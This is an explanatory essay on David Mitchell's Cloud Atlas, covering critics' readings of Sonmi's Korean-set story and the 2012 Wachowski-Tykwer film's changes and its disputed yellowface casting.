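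The parallel with colonial history is loose, because the Prescients do not conquer anyone and the slavers are the neighbouring Kona. But Zachry tells the story, so readers see the technologically superior visitor through the eyes of the people she has come to study. On this reading, Mitchell places Nea So Copros within a history of colonialism, which makes it harder to treat as a standalone fantasy about Asia. It is unclear from the slides whether he is examining the coloniser's point of view there or sharing it.

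### Telling fabricants apart

The purebloods of Nea So Copros believe that fabricants all look the same, which echoes an old insult to Asians. Nicholas Dunlop, in a 2011 essay on Mitchell's fiction as postcolonial critique, calls this "a matter of myopic hegemonic perception", meaning that power has made the purebloods short-sighted. He cites Sonmi's statement that pureblood eyes "cannot discern these differences, but they exist".

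Eve noticed that the US edition lacks this sentence, and also thinks Dunlop misquoted it by leaving out "naked", since Sonmi says "naked eyes". The omitted word weakens Dunlop's argument more than the sentence's absence from the US edition does. Something the naked eye cannot see is usually too small or too faint, and being powerful has nothing to do with it.

Dunlop's point still holds, because both editions contain a line that supports it better. In the UK edition, Sonmi says purebloods "always see us but rarely look at us", and the US wording is nearly the same. Like Dunlop, she faults how purebloods pay attention.

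It also matters that the purebloods who cannot tell one Asian woman from another are Asian themselves, with names like Rhee, Kim and Im, and that the woman they overlook is the one telling the story. Roh and colleagues describe stories that present Asian workers as a mechanical mass, and Sonmi spends much of her interview refuting that idea. But she does so mostly on behalf of servers the reader hardly meets, and apart from Yoona and Sonmi, the women at Papa Song's remain types with numbers.

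Only the US edition contains a direct comment on race. Sonmi tells the Archivist that past society ranked people by money and, "curiously, the quantity of melanin in one's skin". Her own society ranks people by whether they came from a womb or a tank, and her "curiously" makes the older system look just as arbitrary. Eve reads the line as a comment on class and racism in capitalist America.

### How much criticism there is

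The published case against the novel is short. Roh and colleagues give *Cloud Atlas* one paragraph in the introduction to their 2015 collection, and none of the fifteen essays that follow is about it. They do not discuss the brand names or the slavery in Ewing's journal, which are the obvious points in the novel's defence. Jeon raises good questions, but only in teaching slides. Long studies of techno-orientalism were themselves slow to appear. Ho (2017), in *Articulating Asia in SF*, describes the 2015 collection as the first book to analyse techno-orientalism at length as an ideological process, and it was published eleven years after the novel.

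Critics have written plenty about the novel, but often on other subjects. *This Time Round* (Hicks, 2010) reads it through theories of linear and cyclical time, and *The Dialectical Spiral of Form and Theme* (Sui, 2026) deals with its mirrored structure. There seems to be no extended study of Nea So Copros as a picture of Korea, and Korean-language criticism has hardly entered the English debate. Korean readers could judge some things that these critics pass over, such as whether "Juche" works as a joke and whether Boom-Sook Kim is a believable name.

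## How did the 2012 film change Sonmi's story, and why was its casting called yellowface?

Lana and Lilly Wachowski, the sisters who made *The Matrix*, wrote and directed the film of *Cloud Atlas* (2012) with the German director Tom Tykwer. The Wachowskis mostly directed the stories of Sonmi, Zachry and Adam Ewing, and Tykwer directed the other three. The budget was between $100 million and $147 million, which is very large for an independent film, and the sisters put in about $7 million of their own. The film earned $130.5 million worldwide, only $27.1 million of it in the United States.

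Mitchell had thought the book unfilmable, because no audience would put up with six beginnings, the last of them an hour and a half in. The directors dropped the nested structure and cut back and forth among all six stories. They also gave the same actors parts in several of them, so that a familiar face in a new century suggests a soul that has returned. Sonmi's story takes place in 2144 in a city called Neo Seoul, with this cast:

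| Part in Neo Seoul | Actor | Some of the actor's other parts |
|---|---|---|
| Sonmi, a server | Doona Bae (Korean) | Adam Ewing's white wife, Tilda; a Mexican woman |
| Yoona, a server | Zhou Xun (Chinese) | A white villager in Zachry's story; a male hotel manager |
| Hae-Joo Chang, a rebel commander | Jim Sturgess (white) | Adam Ewing |
| Mephi, a member of the ruling board | Hugo Weaving (white) | A hired killer; a female nurse |
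| The Archivist | James D'Arcy (white) | Rufus Sixsmith, Frobisher's lover |
| Seer Rhee, the restaurant manager | Hugh Grant (white) | A cannibal chief |
| Apis, the rebels' leader | Keith David (Black) | A security chief at a nuclear plant |
| Ovid, a male doctor | Halle Berry (Black) | Luisa Rey; a composer's white wife |

### Sonmi and her rescuer

In the novel, Yoona gets her idea of the outside world from a book of fairy tales. In the film, she has a clip from a movie about Timothy Cavendish, the publisher who escapes from a nursing home. The clip is a better guide to her situation than the fairy tales, since Cavendish is also locked up against his will, but it leaves her less to work out for herself.

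Sonmi's education changes more. In the novel she teaches herself, mostly during the fifty days when Boom-Sook forgets her in his laboratory. The film leaves out Boom-Sook and gives her a teacher who chooses what she learns. Hae-Joo Chang, who combines the novel's chauffeur and its postgraduate, rescues her after Yoona's death and introduces her to the banned work of the Soviet dissident Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn and to the full Cavendish film.

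Gabriel Murray, reviewing the film for Strange Horizons, thinks it ruins the story by making Chang an action hero and Sonmi's true love. In one scene, Sonmi clings to a shirtless Chang on a bridge high above the city while he fights off their pursuers. Murray remembers the novel's Sonmi as "a dry, cynical, confident woman" without a romantic protector, and calls Bae's Sonmi "a virtually voiceless waif".

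Calling Sonmi "voiceless" goes too far, because the film keeps her interview with the Archivist and gives her a speech to the whole world. But Murray is right that she no longer narrates the story. In the novel, we learn everything we know about Nea So Copros through her sarcastic account. The film shows the restaurant and the chases directly, and it cuts most of her jokes at purebloods' expense.

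The romance also gives her a different reason to be brave. Sturgess and Bae play the Ewings as well, so Sonmi and Chang appear to be a couple who find each other in more than one life. The novel's Sonmi lacks this comfort because she believes the state staged the rebellion, which gives her reason to doubt Hae-Joo's affection and everything else about him.

The rebellion is staged in the novel, but the filmmakers made it real. Mitchell has a cameo in the Korean scenes as a double agent, but otherwise the rebels are genuine, and Chang dies fighting for them. This change weakens Sonmi as a thinker more than the romance does. Her great feat in the novel is to realize that the rebellion is staged and then take part in it for her own purposes. In the film she still speaks out at the cost of her life, but she has no deception to uncover and is following the rebels' plan.

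Mitchell's comments on adaptation suggest why the film dropped the conspiracy. *Race Representation and the Translation from Text to Screen* (Coates, 2021) summarises a 2012 article in which Mitchell says that films turn a novel's suggestions into "exactitudes" and have to tie up their endings. The conspiracy rests on one prisoner's inference, so it is neither exact nor resolved. The film also had only three hours for six stories, which left little room for it.

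In the novel, Sonmi writes a case for abolition, while in the film she broadcasts her revelations from a station in Hawaii before soldiers attack and capture her. One of her best-known lines in the film, "Our lives are not our own", is about the bonds among all people. In *Queer Posthumanism Through the Wachowskis*, Henry notes that an abbess speaks it first and Sonmi repeats it. The line is more a creed than an argument, and it doesn't specify what purebloods owe to fabricants.

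Another of the film's lines, "Truth is singular", comes from Sonmi's first reply in the US edition. It has less force in the film because she never goes on to say that the state staged the rebellion.

The film does preserve Sonmi's message better after her death. In the novel, Zachry's people cannot understand the language on the recording, but in the film their scripture is based on her testimony, so they worship her for something she actually said.

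### What MANAA objected to

A six-minute trailer in July 2012 showed Jim Sturgess with his eyes altered to look Korean, and complaints soon followed. In October the Media Action Network for Asian Americans (MANAA), an advocacy group then about twenty years old, issued a statement against the casting. *MANAA asserts offensive use of yellowface* (2012), in the Japanese American newspaper Rafu Shimpo, covered the story, and Asakawa's blog post *MANAA criticizes the yellowface depiction of Asians in “Cloud Atlas”* reprinted the whole statement.

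Guy Aoki, MANAA's founding president, objected that non-Asian actors in "really bad yellowface make-up" played every major male character in the Korean story. Yellowface is the use of make-up or prosthetics to make non-Asian actors look East Asian. He named Sturgess, Weaving and D'Arcy, and mentioned that Keith David, who is Black, also played an Asian character. The cast list supports his objection, since the only East Asian actors in leading parts are the two women who play servers.

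Aoki said that Asian Americans at a preview burst out laughing at Weaving, who looked to him like a Vulcan from *Star Trek*. He accused the make-up artists of changing the actors' eyes but ignoring their facial structure and complexion. He thought they had taken more care to make Bae and Zhou look white. He took this to imply that turning an Asian into a white person takes a lot more work than the reverse, which only requires new eyes.

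Not everyone saw that difference in care. *Yo, Is This Racist?* (Ti, 2012), a role-by-role verdict for the website Grantland, calls Zhou's white villager "distractingly unnatural" and says Bae's Tilda "wasn't great, either". The film won make-up prizes at the German Film Awards and the Saturn Awards, but those covered the ageing and the changes of sex as well as the Korean faces. Even if Sturgess had looked perfectly Korean, an Asian actor would still have missed out on the part, which is a more serious complaint than bad make-up.

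The casting of Hae-Joo bothered Aoki most. He described the character as "an action hero who defies the odds", and said Asian American men rarely get to be heroic on screen. He also called Hae-Joo the protagonist of the Korean story and the man who liberates Sonmi. That description doesn't fit the novel. MANAA was asking for better casting of a role that, in Murray's view, pushes Sonmi aside, so a Korean actor would have answered Aoki's objection but not Murray's.

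Finally, Aoki alleged a double standard. He said the directors would not have put a white actor in blackface to play Autua, the enslaved man in Ewing's story, because Black audiences would have been outraged. Autua is a Pacific islander, but the directors cast a Black British actor, David Gyasi. (MANAA's statement mistakenly calls the story's slaves Maori.) Aoki said white actors could play anyone who wasn't Black, while Asian men played nobody important.

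### The defence from reincarnation

In an interview quoted in Covert (2012), *"Cloud Atlas" stirs charges of ethnic insensitivity*, Lilly Wachowski said she welcomed the scrutiny. She said the directors meant to talk about "things that are beyond race", and asked people to see the film before judging it. The request was fair to critics who had seen only the trailer, but MANAA's members had been to a preview. The directors also replied that the cast played many races and nationalities to show "the continuity of souls". Sturgess made matters worse with a tweet that began "Yellowface? Blackface?" and went on to mention frozen yoghurt. Hyperallergic's *Ethnic Cleansing*, an essay on the film's casting, reports that he deleted it.

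A Village Voice columnist defended the film better than its star did, writing in *Cloud Atlas Under Attack From Asian Group* that a film in which races and sexes play one another differs from one that puts a white actor in a single Black role. Berry plays a white woman, an Indian woman and a Korean man. Weaving plays a female nurse, and Susan Sarandon plays a man. The directors first planned for Tom Hanks to play Ovid, the Neo Seoul doctor, as a woman. According to Berry, they gave her the part because they decided it belonged to her soul's journey.

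CinemaBlend's *Why Accusing Cloud Atlas Of Racism Is Missing The Point* explains how viewers who recognise the actors in their different roles can connect stories that have little plot in common. Sturgess helps a slave to freedom as Ewing and again as Hae-Joo. D'Arcy receives Frobisher's letters and later records Sonmi's testimony, so in both lives he preserves someone else's words.

This is a real artistic reason, which most yellowface has lacked, but it doesn't require prosthetics. Jeff Yang, who edited two anthologies of Asian American superhero comics, called the make-up more goofy than offensive in Gizmodo's *Did Cloud Atlas‘ “Yellowface” problem help to sink it*. He suggested that the actors could have played their parts without it and shown the differences through their acting. Viewers would then have recognised them more easily. Ti points out that Berry's make-up as a white woman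 hides her so well that it defeats the purpose.

The birthmark also makes the film's casting harder to defend. The filmmakers kept the comet-shaped mark of the novel's reincarnated soul but cast a different actor as each of the six protagonists. An audience that can accept Sturgess's Ewing and Bae's Sonmi as bearers of the same mark could surely have accepted a Korean actor, instead of Sturgess, as Hae-Joo. Hyperallergic argues that the casting even reverses the film's message, because it implies that our souls "have everything to do with the way we look".

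CinemaBlend also argues that the races may have begun to merge by 2144, so nobody in Neo Seoul is meant to look Korean in our sense. It points out that the make-up artists changed only Keith David's eyes, and it quotes Sonmi's remark in the novel about the quantity of melanin in people's skin. But if race had lost its meaning by 2144, the actors would not have needed eye prosthetics to show the audience that their characters are Asian.

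The casting across race was not equal. White actors played almost all the important Korean men, while Bae and Zhou played small white parts, and no white actor played a Black character. Hyperallergic argues that a white part for Berry or Bae cannot undo the history of racial discrimination behind blackface and yellowface. It also doesn't give Asian men the work they lost. Berry was glad of the chance to "shed my skin", and said she would never have had it on another kind of film. Her pleasure counts in the film's favour, but it also shows how rarely actors of colour get the range that white stars take for granted.

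CinemaBlend concedes the point about roles but guesses that an expensive independent film needed famous actors, most of whom are white. The film's financing was precarious. But the need for famous actors is circular as a general excuse, because Asian actors can't become famous enough to lead expensive films if those films won't cast them.

### The servers on screen

The make-up dispute was mostly about men, but Tony Le of Racebending.com, a campaign for fair casting, objected to how the film portrayed the women at Papa Song's. He told Gizmodo that rows of nearly identical, replaceable servers reinforce the idea that all Asians are the same. He also saw in them the "lotus blossom" stereotype of a beautiful, doll-like Asian woman who exists for men's pleasure. Their rule "Honor thy consumer" sounded to him like a mix of the Bible and Confucian respect for family.

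Much of this applies to the novel too, but there Sonmi argues against it. In the film, Bae plays Sonmi, another server and a prostitute, all of the same type, so viewers see identical fabricants, much as the purebloods do. Michael Le, also of Racebending, said the casting of the men made this worse, because the women are clones and the only "real" Asians with any depth are white men.

Tony Le wondered why the story needed Neo Seoul, since Neo-Manhattan would have served the same social criticism and removed any need for yellowface. That change would also have removed the reason for casting Bae, but his question about the setting is a good one. Lee observes in *Science Fiction Representations of Cyborgs in Kim Ch’o-yŏp’s “My Space Heroine”* that Western films had long used Tokyo and Hong Kong for their neon-lit, technological Asia, and that *Cloud Atlas* moves it to Seoul and uses Sonmi to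 represent it.

LeiLani Nishime's 2017 article in the *Journal of Asian American Studies*, "Whitewashing Yellow Futures", examines gender, labour and technology in *Cloud Atlas*, *Ex Machina* and *Advantageous*. Grouping the films shifts attention from casting to the jobs Asian women do in imagined futures. In *Ex Machina*, an inventor keeps a silent android, who looks Japanese, to serve his meals and satisfy him sexually. In *Advantageous*, an Asian American mother who is losing her job as the face of a cosmetic company has her mind moved into a younger body to keep the job. In *Cloud Atlas*, a company makes Sonmi to work as a waitress. All three women work in service or in selling beauty, and an employer can design or replace their bodies.

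Casting Korean men in *Cloud Atlas* would not have changed that. Saying that race will have stopped mattering by 2144 does not help either. In *Future Race*, a short text for the San Francisco Museum of Modern Art, Nishime prefers a future in which "race matters, but how it matters has not yet been decided". The Wachowskis' future is less open, because Asian women still wait on tables in it even though the Wachowskis say that race is superficial.

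### From flop to retrospective

Reviewers disagreed sharply about the film. Roger Ebert gave it four stars out of four, while *Time* and the *Village Voice* both named it the worst film of 2012, though the *Voice*'s columnist defended it. Gizmodo asked whether yellowface had driven away the Wachowskis' left-wing audience, but it had only opinions to go on, not audience figures. The film also had other problems, since American filmgoers who did buy tickets gave it only a C+ in the CinemaScore poll.

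Academic critics have tended to admire the idea of casting actors across race and sex but distrust its results. Henry follows Donna Peberdy in treating the ensemble as a metaphor for global connection, and compares its crossing of race and sex to vaudeville. She also reports the objection that the film erases people's differences by stressing what they share. Estrada (2014), in *Cloud Atlas’ Queer Tiki Kitsch*, applies that objection to the film's treatment of Polynesians, arguing that the lack of Indigenous representation undermines its humanist message. *Racism or condescension*, in the Toronto Review of Books, calls the charges of racism "somewhat misguided" and, as its title suggests, objects to condescension instead.

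The dispute resurfaced in 2017, when Scarlett Johansson starred in a remake of the Japanese animated film *Ghost in the Shell*. MANAA protested that her character turns out to have been a Japanese woman named Motoko Kusanagi. Los Angeles Times' *Asian American media group condemns Scarlett Johansson in ‘Ghost in the Shell’* (2017) includes Doona Bae among the actresses MANAA said could have played the role.

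People called Johansson's casting whitewashing rather than yellowface because she wore no prosthetics to look Asian. Chan explains in *Cosmopolitan Pleasures and Affects* that yellowface imitates an Asian body, whereas whitewashing removes it from the screen. She compares yellowface with chinoiserie, the "Chinese" porcelain and furniture that European factories made for European buyers. In both cases, the people whose culture is being sold have no part in making the product.

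Those who made the film of *Cloud Atlas* have remained fond of it, though the compliments cited here don't address the make-up. In 2013 Mitchell called it "magnificent" and praised the casting, especially Hanks, Berry and Broadbent. Hanks said in 2017 that it had altered his "entire consciousness", and Grant said in 2024 that it had saved his career.

In a tenth-anniversary essay for the website Black Girl Nerds, Koehler, who is of Sri Lankan and Lithuanian descent, calls the yellowface criticism legitimate "on one hand" but thinks it overlooks how many actors play characters of another race or sex. She notices that white actors play every villain and reads this as a comment on white power. Tony Le had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same casting, because Weaving's robed Korean tyrant reminded him of Fu Manchu. Koehler also praises the film for having no white saviour. This is true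 of the characters, since Hae-Joo is Korean, but harder to say of what appears on screen, where a white man in make-up carries long stretches of a Korean woman's story.

Korean opinion has had little place in this argument. A reviewer for London Korean Links, a British website about Korean culture, thought *Cloud Atlas* was a Hollywood film that a Korean actor could be proud of. He was tired of seeing Korean stars in martial-arts parts and found it refreshing that Bae didn't have to swing a sword. He also noticed the Korean musician Hwang Byungki and a Korean choir from Berlin in the credits.

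On 10 February 2027, the University of Southern California will open a retrospective of Bae's work with a screening of *Cloud Atlas*. Three scholars of Korean cinema will discuss her career before the film. The university's Korean Studies Institute is one of the organisers, and USC Visions and Voices, which is presenting the event, describes the film as her "first foray in Hollywood".
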